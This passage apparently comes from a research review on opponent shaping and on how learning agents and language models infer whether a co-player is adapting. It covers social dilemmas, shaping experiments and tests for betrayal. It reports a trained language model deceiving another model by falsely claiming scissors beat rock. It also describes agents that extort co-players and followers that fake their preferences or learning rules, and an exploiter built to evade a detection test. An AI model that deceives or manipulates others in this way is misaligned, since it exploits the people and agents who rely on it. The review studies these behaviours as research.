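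Balaguer and colleagues went furthest from the training conditions by testing their agent on people. Four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the agent divides it among them to make the group as well off as possible. The agent had trained on simulated players that learned by gradient steps. In 236 groups of people, each playing ten rounds with a given rule, it did better than simpler rules such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contributions. However, many participants dropped out and a program filled in their responses at random, so the researchers had to remove these responses, which made up 39 per cent of the total. The test was also easy because the agent was designed to benefit the group, and a division that makes contributing worthwhile should work on anyone who responds to incentives, however they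 learn.

The best evidence that an agent can cope with unfamiliar learning programs comes from the tournament in which LOLA took second place in the prisoner's dilemma. The winner, Lee and colleagues' DUOS, learns an update rule. After each match, a network takes the agent's own experience and payoff table as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. In the first stage of training, 40 per cent of the agent's partners were copies of itself, 40 per cent were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Each of six further rounds added a program trained to exploit the current rule.

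None of the rival shaping methods was among these partners, yet DUOS had the highest average score over all the games in the tournament. It also scored highest when playing against itself, which is less surprising because of how it was trained. When it trained with copies of itself, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both players' returns, so it learned to cooperate with copies partly because they rewarded it for the other player's success.

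### More than two players

An agent has less influence over each learner when there are more of them to influence. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) placed one Shaper among naive learners in groups of three to five. In groups of three, the Shaper exploited the others in all four games. As the groups grew, its advantage over naive learning shrank, especially in games where cooperation is rewarded only if most players cooperate.

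One likely reason is that a player in these games has to make the same move towards everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma for several players, each cooperator loses 1 point to give every other player 2. An agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector also punishes those who cooperated, so no learner's reward depends much on what that learner did.

Souly and colleagues then varied the number of Shapers, which trained together as a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. It fell once Shapers were in the majority, because they exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. In a game where a single player has to clear the snow for everyone, more Shapers made it easier to settle which naive learner would do the work. Adding Shapers did not raise welfare in Stag Hunt or a shared-resource game, where most players have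 to cooperate.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar decline in rock-paper-scissors with three and four players. Meta-MAPG still did better than the method that ignores influence, but both earned less as the group grew, because the others moved to random play more quickly. Advantage Alignment is easier to extend to more players, since its formula adds one correction for each additional co-player. Duque and colleagues used it this way in their simulated economy of companies and investors. But it avoids the meta-game only because it assumes how the others learn and choose.

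## Can sequence models and language models infer a co-player's adaptation during play?

M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG learn to influence co-players whose weights change between episodes. But a co-player can also adapt during a game, in which case an agent can infer the adaptation only from the moves of that game. Weis and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce agents that adapt during play and cooperate with each other, provided they train with a varied set of co-players.

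### Practising with a mixed pool

The agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each agent's policy is a small recurrent network that takes the whole game so far as input. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy defined by five random cooperation probabilities. It can infer which kind of co-player it faces only from the co-player's moves.

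The fixed policies differ so much that an agent does well only if it works out its current co-player's behaviour and adjusts to it. Training against them doesn't teach cooperation directly, because in a long game constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7 per cent of them.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent had estimated, and treats the other player as part of the environment. The other was their own, called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). Here the network learns to predict how a game will continue, including the co-player's moves, the rewards and the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds. It then chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

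p(a | history) · e^(β · Q(history, a))

where p is the network's prediction of the agent's own move and Q is the average simulated return. With β at 0.01, a difference of ten points in simulated return changes the odds by only about 10 per cent. After each batch of games, the researchers retrain the network on all the games so far, so these small shifts add up over 30 phases.

In experiments with ten random seeds, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if they received a label at the start of each game that identified the co-player, or if they trained only with another learning agent. For PPI, removing the fixed policies also removed them from the games used to pretrain the network, which might have contributed to the result, but A2C has no such pretraining and its agents still ended in defection.

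The failure with labels is more surprising because the agents had more information. A likely reason is that an agent given labels can adjust to each fixed policy without watching its moves, and can learn a separate way of playing against learners. It then doesn't need to react to what a learner does, so the learner can't influence it by rewarding cooperation.

### From best response to extortion to cooperation

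To find out why the mixed pool works, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed policies. Within a single game, it inferred its co-player's behavior and switched to the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since an agent that switches to whatever earns the most reward will cooperate if cooperation earns slightly more than defection.

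Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation during the game, and the weight updates between games reinforced this until both cooperated. COALA agents also moved from extortion to cooperation, but they needed separate naive learners to train against. In the mixed pool, each agent fills both roles, because it adapts quickly within a game and, through weight updates between games, learns to exploit how others adapt.

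The stages gave less clear results with A2C. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extortioner. Its play was irregular, so Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated trick that worked on that particular agent. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

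Games from early in the mixed-pool training fit this account. Two learning agents each tried to extort the other in the opening rounds, and both cooperated more as the game went on. The learning agents mostly defected against fixed policies that did not reciprocate.

### What these agents infer

A PPI agent's network predicts the next move from the full history, so it can capture a co-player's adaptation without an explicit model of a learning rule. The agent doesn't estimate the co-player's learning speed or goal, and it has no separate hypothesis that the co-player is adapting.

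We can expect a sequence model to predict only the kinds of adaptation that appeared in its training. Weis and colleagues did not test their agents with co-players that learn by another method, or that update their weights during a game. They measured rewards and cooperation, so their results also don't show whether an agent distinguishes a defection that is part of a co-player's adjustment from one that begins a lasting pattern of defection.

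Weis and colleagues also analysed where PPI training can converge. They define a predictive equilibrium as a state in which each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that the agents' own policies produce. They proved that such an equilibrium exists if agents may randomise over networks, and that a local version exists under standard conditions. But as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the predictions need to be accurate only about play that occurs, so the equilibrium doesn't rule out mutual defection.

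### Language models that shape a learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave language models the task that Shaper learned with a recurrent network. Their base model was Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, a small language model. It receives a description of the game and outputs a single token that represents its move.

In the baseline, two naive learners see only the moves of the previous round. In the shaping experiments, one of them becomes a shaper, which also sees a running count of each combination of moves. As in the meta-game, the shaper updates its weights only after a whole trial, while its co-player updates after every episode.

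The table gives average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

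In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The shaper therefore defected almost all the time against a co-player that almost always cooperated. As with M-FOS, the shaper's reward was higher than the maximum of about 3.67 that a fixed policy could get against a co-player that plays its best response to that policy. The rewards come from games played after training, so they show how the naive learner behaved once it had been shaped, but not how long it would have kept behaving that way if it had continued to learn.

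Shaping helped both players when their interests were more aligned. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled for hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted stags. In the last game in the table, where the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper taught its co-player to cooperate.

The running count alone does not explain the shaper's success. When the researchers gave a naive learner similar counts for the current episode, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the learner with the counts came out ahead in 80 per cent of runs with one set of action names but never with another, which suggests that the models' initial tendencies determined the outcome.

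It is less clear that the shaper infers anything about its co-player's adaptation. The counts leave out the order of events, so the same prompt can describe both a co-player becoming more cooperative and one becoming less so. The shaper might simply have learned a schedule that works on this kind of learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation.

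### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning makes language models greedy in social dilemmas, and that Advantage Alignment can make them reciprocate. The most demanding of their three games is Trust-and-Split, which they designed. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to take. They do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let the coins go to whoever values them more.

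Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all built on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Greedy agents trained on their own reward, cooperative agents on the sum of both players' rewards, and the others with Advantage Alignment. These were the average rewards per round:

| Pair | Agent named first | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
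| Cooperative against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy co-players and did fairly well with each other, but they exploited cooperative agents that did not punish them. In one game, an agent answered a greedy proposal with another, then cooperated again once the other player did. Like tit-for-tat, this behaviour does not require a view about why the other player was greedy.

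The model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B partly by deceiving it. Sometimes, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

Weis and colleagues suggest that varied co-players and standard training could be enough for much larger models to cooperate, since these models already learn in context. An experiment by Piche and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They trained language models against a mixture of current and earlier versions of themselves but left out the Advantage Alignment term, and every run ended in greedy play. This isn't a direct test, because earlier versions of one model are probably much less varied than random policies. With the term included, two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down.

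### What language models assume without special training

Most language models that play these games were not trained for them, so what they infer about a co-player comes from general training and the prompt. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma in seven tournaments, mostly against programs such as tit-for-tat. They collected almost 32,000 moves, and the models had to explain each one. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and are old by now. The most advanced were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

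Two language models then coded a tenth of the explanations for whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. Both coders found one in about three quarters of the explanations from the OpenAI and Google models. But one coder required a view about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves. Neither had to record whether an explanation treated the opponent as a learner.

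When the published explanations name a strategy, they usually name a fixed one, such as always cooperating or tit-for-tat. One explanation by Gemini comes closer to describing a process. After eight rounds of mutual defection, Gemini wrote that the opponent either has a strategy of defecting or "has become locked into mutual defection". The second possibility could have been a reason to try cooperating, but Gemini defected again.

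The models were slightly less likely to discuss the opponent's strategy after a defection than after cooperation. For Gemini, the rate fell from 78.5 to 70.2 per cent. How often a model cooperated after the other player alone had defected depended on the model and on the other entrants. In the tournament with all three firms' models, Claude did so 63 per cent of the time, OpenAI's model 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. In an earlier tournament with many fixed programs, the rates were 16 per cent for OpenAI's model and 3 per cent for Gemini.

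A program that explicitly modelled its opponent as having a fixed policy was even less forgiving. It used Bayes' rule to choose between four types of opponent: tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and a "grim" player that defects forever after a single defection. In the three-company tournament, it cooperated only 4 per cent of the time after such a defection, yet it tied with Gemini for first place. It also did best in the earlier tournament, where most opponents did have fixed policies.

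### How a belief about the opponent forms

Explanations written for each move don't show when a model reached its conclusion. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. They interrupted the model after every sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about its own next move. They used the probabilities it assigned to the answers to measure its belief and its intended action. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim.

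The model usually settled on an opponent type before it settled on a move. Its belief about the opponent's type stopped changing at a median of 29 per cent of the way through its reasoning against a constant defector, and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. Its intended move stopped changing at around 98 per cent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse.

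The model had the most trouble with tit-for-tat. The average probability it gave to the correct type fell from 56 per cent in the first ten rounds to 43 per cent in the last ten, while the model's own probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 per cent. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. The average probability it gave to cooperation, the best reply to tit-for-tat, fell from 71 per cent before reasoning to 35 per cent afterwards. In 95 per cent of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong type, it had held the right one earlier and abandoned it while reasoning.

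Because the model saw only the last ten rounds, some of this confusion is unavoidable while it keeps defecting. But it could have run the test described earlier by cooperating for two rounds. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points, mutual defection 1 and unanswered cooperation 0, and the prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. Two cooperative moves would lose an expected 1.7 points against a constant defector, while returning to cooperation would gain an expected 3.7 against tit-for-tat. The test is therefore worthwhile if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 32 per cent. The model assigned it a higher probability than that on average, but the average combines games in which the model put tit-for-tat close to certain with games in which it had ruled it out.

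These results cannot show whether the model would have considered that its opponent might be learning. The prompt described the opponent as fixed, all five answers to the question about the opponent's type were fixed strategies, and no opponent changed its policy. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had already reported that language models rarely restore cooperation after a betrayal. This study adds evidence that a wrong belief about the opponent can come before the decision to defect.

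### Stated and internal beliefs

A model's written account of its opponent may differ from the information it holds internally. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear predictors to identify an opponent's strategy from the internal activations of three open models. The predictors were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. Payne and Alloui-Cros's sample of written explanations may therefore understate what their models had inferred about their opponents.

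The internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and the most recent moves, and over long games they drifted away from what Bayes' rule implies. Giving too much weight to the opening moves will make an estimate slow to reflect a real change in a learner's policy. The models also used their estimates poorly, since playing the best response to them would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. The prompt in the repeated games included a warning that players might adapt, but the opponents there chose their moves with fixed probabilities, so the study did not test how well the models recognise adaptation.

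Some methods for improving language models' play start by modeling the opponent as a fixed policy. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies this approach to repeated negotiation, starting from fictitious play, which estimates the opponent's policy by counting its past actions. Exact counts are of little use in conversation because people and models rarely repeat a sentence, so the method has a language model simulate the opponent instead.

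### Tests with opponents that adapt

Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included co-players that could adapt during a match, such as the other language models, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations recognised this. None of these studies measures whether an untrained language model can recognise a learner in a cooperation dilemma. The nearest test, in Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), uses a game of pure conflict. Language models played 50 rounds of hide-and-seek, in which both players choose between two actions and the seeker wins if the choices match. The simplest belief-updating opponent learns which action the model tends to choose. More advanced ones assume the model is also a learner and try to predict what it has learned. Because the researchers programmed these opponents, they knew exactly what each one believed and how likely it was to make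 each move.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could carry out the opponents' calculations almost perfectly when it was given their rules. When it was also told the opponent's current belief, it chose the best action in 96 per cent of decisions, up from 67 per cent. But it was poor at inferring such beliefs from the record of play. Its forecasts of the opponent's next move were typically off by about 25 percentage points, and asking it to state the opponent's belief first did not reliably improve them. Its estimates of that belief were off by 16 points, whereas answering 50 per cent every time would have been off by 11.

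A model can also play better without modeling its opponent better. Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of good moves, which raised its payoff against the most advanced opponent in the training set. In a separate test on six matches, a similarly trained model forecast the opponent's moves less accurately than a constant guess of 50 per cent.

Training the Qwen model directly on the opponents' action probabilities worked better, as long as the model was given the opponent's type and settings. Its typical error was 11 points with these details and 23 when it had to infer them from the moves. Further training, with the details left out of half the examples, reduced the error when they were missing from 22 points to 18. The gain came from better forecasts of the opponents that model other learners, while forecasts of the simplest learner got worse.

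## Do learner models reduce false readings of betrayal?

In theory they can. In the earlier example, the agent that had a recovering learner among its hypotheses was much slower to conclude that it faced a defector. But none of the experiments in this report measures whether this happens in practice. Their results on cooperation and payoffs are only indirect evidence.

### What a direct test would look like

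An experimenter would pair the same adapting co-player with two agents that are identical except that one models it as a fixed policy and the other as a learner. In some games the co-player would be a naive learner whose cooperation dips and then recovers, and in others it would switch permanently to defection. Because the experimenter programmed the co-player, they would know why it defected each time. Retaliating against the naive learner would count as a false reading of betrayal, and continuing to cooperate with the permanent defector would count as a missed betrayal.

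Both agents would have to start from the same recorded history, because differences in their play would soon lead their co-players to behave differently. The experimenter should also record the probability each agent assigns to each explanation, since an agent such as tit-for-tat can retaliate without estimating the cause.

The invented numbers from the earlier example show why both errors matter. Suppose the agent cooperates for three rounds, then retaliates if it puts the probability that the other agent is a defector above some threshold. The learner has a 50, 50 and 30 per cent chance of defecting in the three rounds, and the defector has a 90 per cent chance in each.

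| Agent's hypotheses | Threshold for retaliating | Retaliates against the learner | Fails to retaliate against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 70% | 40% | 3% |
| Two types | 99% | 7.5% | 27% |
| Three types, including a learner | 70% | 7.5% | 27% |
| Three types, including a learner | 20% | 22.5% | 11% |

Adding the learner hypothesis cuts false readings from 40 to 7.5 per cent at a threshold of 70 per cent. But the two-type agent gets exactly the same figures by raising its threshold to 99 per cent, so the extra hypothesis has so far only made the agent more cautious.

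The last row, where the threshold is 20 per cent, is different because the three-type agent's response depends on the order of the moves. It retaliates after two defections if one of them came in the third round, but not if the co-player defected twice and then cooperated. The two-type agent ignores order, so it can't make this distinction. If it switched at random between its two thresholds so that it also misread 22.5 per cent of learners, it would miss 16 per cent of defectors, compared with 11 per cent for the three-type agent. To show that one agent is better at telling learners from defectors, an experiment would have to find a gap like this when both agents misread the same share of learners.

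Higher cooperation doesn't show that learner models reduce false readings of betrayal. An agent that always cooperates never retaliates by mistake, but it misses every betrayal. An agent that successfully shapes its co-player's learning gives the co-player less reason to defect, so it has fewer defections to interpret. COALA agents zapped each other less in CleanUp-lite, for instance, but they may have had less to retaliate for.

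### Testing for a learning rule

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. Its agent, learning tit-for-tat, checks whether the co-player is following a cooperative learning rule, rather than judging single moves, and punishes the co-player if it is not. The people who deploy the agents would have to agree beforehand on what counts as cooperative. In the experiments, a cooperative learner tries to maximise the sum of both players' rewards.

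The agent sees the co-player's moves but not its policy, so it fits two models to those moves. The first is a cooperative learner that explores less over time. The agent trains its own copy of this learner and estimates how much the co-player explored at the start. The second is a flexible network that learns to imitate the co-player's moves, whether or not they are cooperative. If the cooperative model fits recent moves about as well as the flexible one, the agent cooperates. Otherwise it punishes the co-player for one episode of 20 rounds.

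Because the cooperative model includes exploration, a defection is weak evidence of betrayal early in training and much stronger evidence later. The learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. If the learner estimates that cooperating is worth one point more than defecting, it defects 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but less than once in 20,000 rounds at 0.1.

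To compare the two models, the agent calculates the average log probability each assigned to the co-player's recent moves and takes the difference. It then resamples the data many times to see how much this difference could vary by chance. It detects a defection if a chosen quantile q of the resampled differences is negative.

Suppose the cooperative model expects cooperation in 90 per cent of rounds, but the co-player cooperated in only 14 of the last 20, so the flexible model has learned a rate of 70 per cent. The average difference is −0.15, and the resampled values have a standard deviation of about 0.24. At q = 0.55 the relevant value is −0.12, so the agent punishes, while at q = 0.95 it is +0.24, so the agent does not punish.

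Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly only when it predicts that it will escape detection. The exploiter also ended up cooperating, apparently because it learned to anticipate punishment.

The choice of q mattered early on. These are average rewards over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of the first table and standard errors of up to 0.1. The agent's reward comes first:

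| Agent's test | Honest co-player with a lenient test | Exploiter that expects a lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (q = 0.55) | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| Lenient (q = 0.95) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

With the sensitive test, the agent gains 0.50 a round against the exploiter, but the honest co-player loses 0.27, most likely because the agent punishes it for defections that never happened. The agent's own reward with the honest co-player is slightly higher, though the difference is close to the margin of error. The agent defects while it punishes, and an honest co-player of this design doesn't retaliate during the punishment. An agent's reward can therefore be a poor measure of how accurately it interprets others' behavior.

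Clifton and Riché found one source of false detections in the Coin Game, where an agent can often reach a coin by several equally short paths. The estimated values of these paths differ slightly, and a low temperature magnifies the differences. If two paths differ by 0.05 and the temperature is 0.01, the model gives the lower-valued path a probability below 1 per cent, so an honest co-player that takes it looks like a defector. They fixed this by treating values within 0.25 of each other as equal.

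A harder problem is that the agent treats only one kind of learner as innocent. It punished a naive selfish learner for not following the cooperative rule, giving up some of its own reward to do so. Clifton and Riché count this as correct behaviour, which it is given their aim of deterring selfish algorithms. But the agent doesn't distinguish a learner that has drifted into defection from one that set out to exploit it. The study also doesn't test a version of the agent that models others as fixed policies, and it reports rewards and cooperation but not how often each error occurred.

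### What people do against opponents who learn

Researchers infer a person's model of an opponent from the person's choices, or change what the person believes about the opponent, because they cannot set the model directly.

Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) took the first approach and had pairs of strangers play an inspection game. An employer decides whether to inspect, and an employee decides whether to work. The employer earns 100 cents by not inspecting an employee who works and 25 cents by catching one who shirks. The employee earns 50 cents by working during an inspection or shirking without one. Otherwise, each player earns nothing.

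The study compared three models of the players: reinforcement learning, which repeats moves that have been well rewarded; fictitious play; and influence learning, which adds to fictitious play a correction for how the player's own move will change the opponent's behaviour. For example, an employer who frequently inspects makes the employee more likely to work, and can then gain by not inspecting.

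Each model was fitted to a player's first 70 rounds and used to predict the last 30. Across the 30 players, the influence model had the lowest prediction error, at 0.674, compared with 0.685 for fictitious play and 0.687 for reinforcement learning. Giving each move a 50 per cent chance would produce an error of 0.693. The influence model typically gave a player's actual move a probability of 51.0 per cent, while the others gave it 50.4 and 50.3. There is therefore evidence that people consider their own influence, but it is weak, partly because players in such a game try to be unpredictable.

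Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, varied what 26 participants believed about the game they were playing. Participants chose between two options, 60 times against each of four programs. One program chose at random with a bias towards one option, and the other three adapted to the participant. In half of the games, participants thought they were playing hide-and-seek with each other, and in the other half they thought they were choosing between slot machines. The programs and the feedback were the same in both halves.

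Participants made about 31 correct choices out of 60 when they believed they were playing people, and about 29 when they believed they were playing slot machines (on average, 1.79 more correct than wrong choices per game, compared with 1.28 fewer). The difference was small but statistically significant. It disappeared against the random program, where a model of a learner doesn't help, so greater effort in the social game probably doesn't explain it. When participants thought their opponents were human, the models that best fitted their choices represented the opponent as a learner, most often one that might itself be modelling the participant.

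This experiment meets half of the direct test's requirements by keeping the co-player the same and changing only the player's assumptions. However, participants always played the slot machines second, so fatigue could have contributed to the result. One player's gain was also always the other's loss, so the game had no cooperation to betray or harmless adaptation to forgive.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) used a game in which two firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 a round. If both cut production to 27, each would earn 1,458. Each of the 681 participants played 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms, without being told which.

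People rarely used the opponent's learning to establish cooperation. They mostly used it to make the algorithm produce less. On average they produced 48 units and the computers 34. One algorithm always chose the best response to the person's previous quantity, so it cut production when the person produced a lot. Against this algorithm, 19 per cent of first-time players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round, as did 32 per cent of those who played again. Against four of the algorithms, at most 3 per cent of players tried to start with low production on both sides. Against the fifth, which copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round, the share rose from 1 per cent of first-time players to 16 per cent of those who played again.

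One player found a cycle of about 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. The player loses money in the first round but drives the algorithm out of the market, then profits in the next three rounds while the algorithm returns. The cycle earns the player 1,520 a round, within 2 points of the best possible cycle. Ignoring random variation, the algorithm earns about 420, a third of its equilibrium profit.

Most people did less well. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit even against the algorithms that were easiest to push into producing less. Nobody could exploit the copying algorithm, because it matched high production, which lowered both players' profits. People were also less aggressive towards other people than towards computers, so these results may exaggerate how aggressive they would be towards a human learner.

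### Excusing a real betrayal

An agent that models its co-player as a learner may be too generous. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) reports that when two copies of an algorithm called S++ played Chicken, each first tried to bully the other and switched to fair strategies when that failed. Against another learning algorithm that gave way, S++ quickly learned to keep bullying. If a co-player had excused the early bullying as a phase of learning, S++ could have continued it permanently.

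An agent may also mistake a committed refuser for a slow learner, since the two look almost the same after one update. What the agent does while it gathers more evidence can matter more than how long it waits. Suppose a refuser cooperates by accident in 10 per cent of rounds, while a slow learner starts at the same rate and raises it by one percentage point a round as long as the agent reciprocates. Against the refuser, the evidence takes about 30 rounds on average to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1. With the payoffs of the first table, an agent that cooperates throughout those rounds loses about 30 points compared with defecting. An agent that plays tit-for-tat loses only about 3, because it cooperates only after the refuser's accidents.

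Waiting doesn't help if the co-player is acting deceptively. Researchers have studied this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn them by trying different strategies and observing the responses. But *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that a follower who knows this has a reason to respond as if it had different payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies how a follower can get the best outcome for itself that this deception makes possible.

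The game with Up, Down, Left and Right from the first section shows what a follower can gain by deceiving a leader who learns. The row player leads by committing to play Up with probability u. The column player earns 2u from Right and 1 − u from Left, so an honest follower plays Right whenever u is at least 1/3. A leader who learns this commits to exactly 1/3 and earns 3.67, while the follower earns 0.67. A deceptive follower plays Left unless u is 1. The leader then concludes that it must always play Up to get the follower to play Right. Committing to Up lowers the leader's payoff to 3 and triples the follower's to 2.

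These two papers are about faked preferences, but a co-player could also fake how it learns. In the helping game, an honest learner's return is 2ab − b, so it stops increasing its help b when the agent's help a falls to 0.5. A dishonest co-player could instead adjust its help as if its return were 1.25ab − b, and cut back whenever a is below 0.8. An agent that believed this would keep a at 0.8 to retain the co-player's full help. The co-player would then earn 0.6 in each round instead of 0, and every update the agent saw would be consistent with an ordinary learner.

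People differ in how readily they deceive in this way. *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* (2010) sorted players into three types by how much they manipulated their partner's beliefs about them.

### How much patience to allow

Let F be what the agent loses by retaliating against a harmless co-player, and M what it loses by continuing to cooperate with a hostile one. If p is the probability that the co-player is hostile, retaliation is the better choice when

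p > F / (F + M)

With the payoffs in the first table, the agent loses one point for each round of broken cooperation and one for each round it cooperates with a defector. Suppose retaliation would end cooperation for the remaining 40 rounds, while an agent that waited would recognise a real defector within five more rounds. The agent should then retaliate only if it is at least 89 per cent sure it has been betrayed. If it could lose 100 points by missing a single betrayal, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. Against a fixed extortioner, the agent can lose more by retaliating than by tolerating the betrayal, as the first section showed.

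Shorter punishments make false readings less harmful. If the agent punishes for five rounds and cooperation then resumes, F falls from 40 to 5 and the threshold from 89 to 50 per cent, so the agent can react to weaker evidence. This only works if the co-player returns to cooperation, and two agents that punish each other's punishments may never do so. Clifton and Riché's agents avoid this cycle by announcing when they are punishing.

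The agent in *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) ignores a deviation unless it substantially lowers the agent's own expected payoff. If the agent retaliates, it stops once the co-player is slightly worse off than it would have been without deviating, rather than after a set length of time. Both a learner and a deliberate exploiter then find that deviating left them worse off, so the agent doesn't need to know which it faces. The paper notes that more leniency can sometimes end cycles of needless punishment.

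A co-player that knows a fixed limit on patience can exploit it by stopping just short of it. In Clifton and Riché's game between designers, each designer chose how sensitive to make a test, and one of them could choose an exploiter instead. In equilibrium, the designer without that option used the lenient test 88 per cent of the time and the sensitive one 12 per cent. The other designer still chose the exploiter 12 per cent of the time, and the expected rewards were −1.23 and −1.08. Over longer games, every pairing Clifton and Riché tried settled into mutual cooperation.

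Probes are less reliable against a co-player that is pretending. In the Stackelberg example, when the leader tries u = 0.5, the deceptive follower loses half a point because it has to play Left for 0.5 when Right would give it 1. But a successful deception gains it 1.33 points more in every later round, so it would recover the loss from even three such probes in two rounds. A probe deters deception only if the co-player would lose more by faking its response than it would gain from the deception. Keeping up the pretense can also make a co-player harmless, as when the exploiter had to cooperate to pass Clifton and Riché's test.

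Finally, the agent can keep a fixed-policy hypothesis alongside the learner one. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent probability that the other agent is a fixed defector, which defects in 90 per cent of rounds, and a 95 per cent probability that it is a recovering learner, which defects in 30 per cent. Each defection then triples the odds of a fixed defector. The probability rises to 59 per cent after three defections in a row and 81 per cent after four. The low starting probability delays the conclusion by a few rounds but doesn't prevent it, as long as the learner hypothesis makes predictions that can fail.

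Some evidence suggests that people do something similar. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* reports that when a partner's intentions kept changing, people's play was best explained by a mixture of two influence models, one for a cooperative partner and one for a competitive partner. Both models learn in the same way but start from different assumptions, and a controller compares how reliable each has been. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, most participants could also adjust to changes in how sophisticated their opponents were, though some were much better at it than others.
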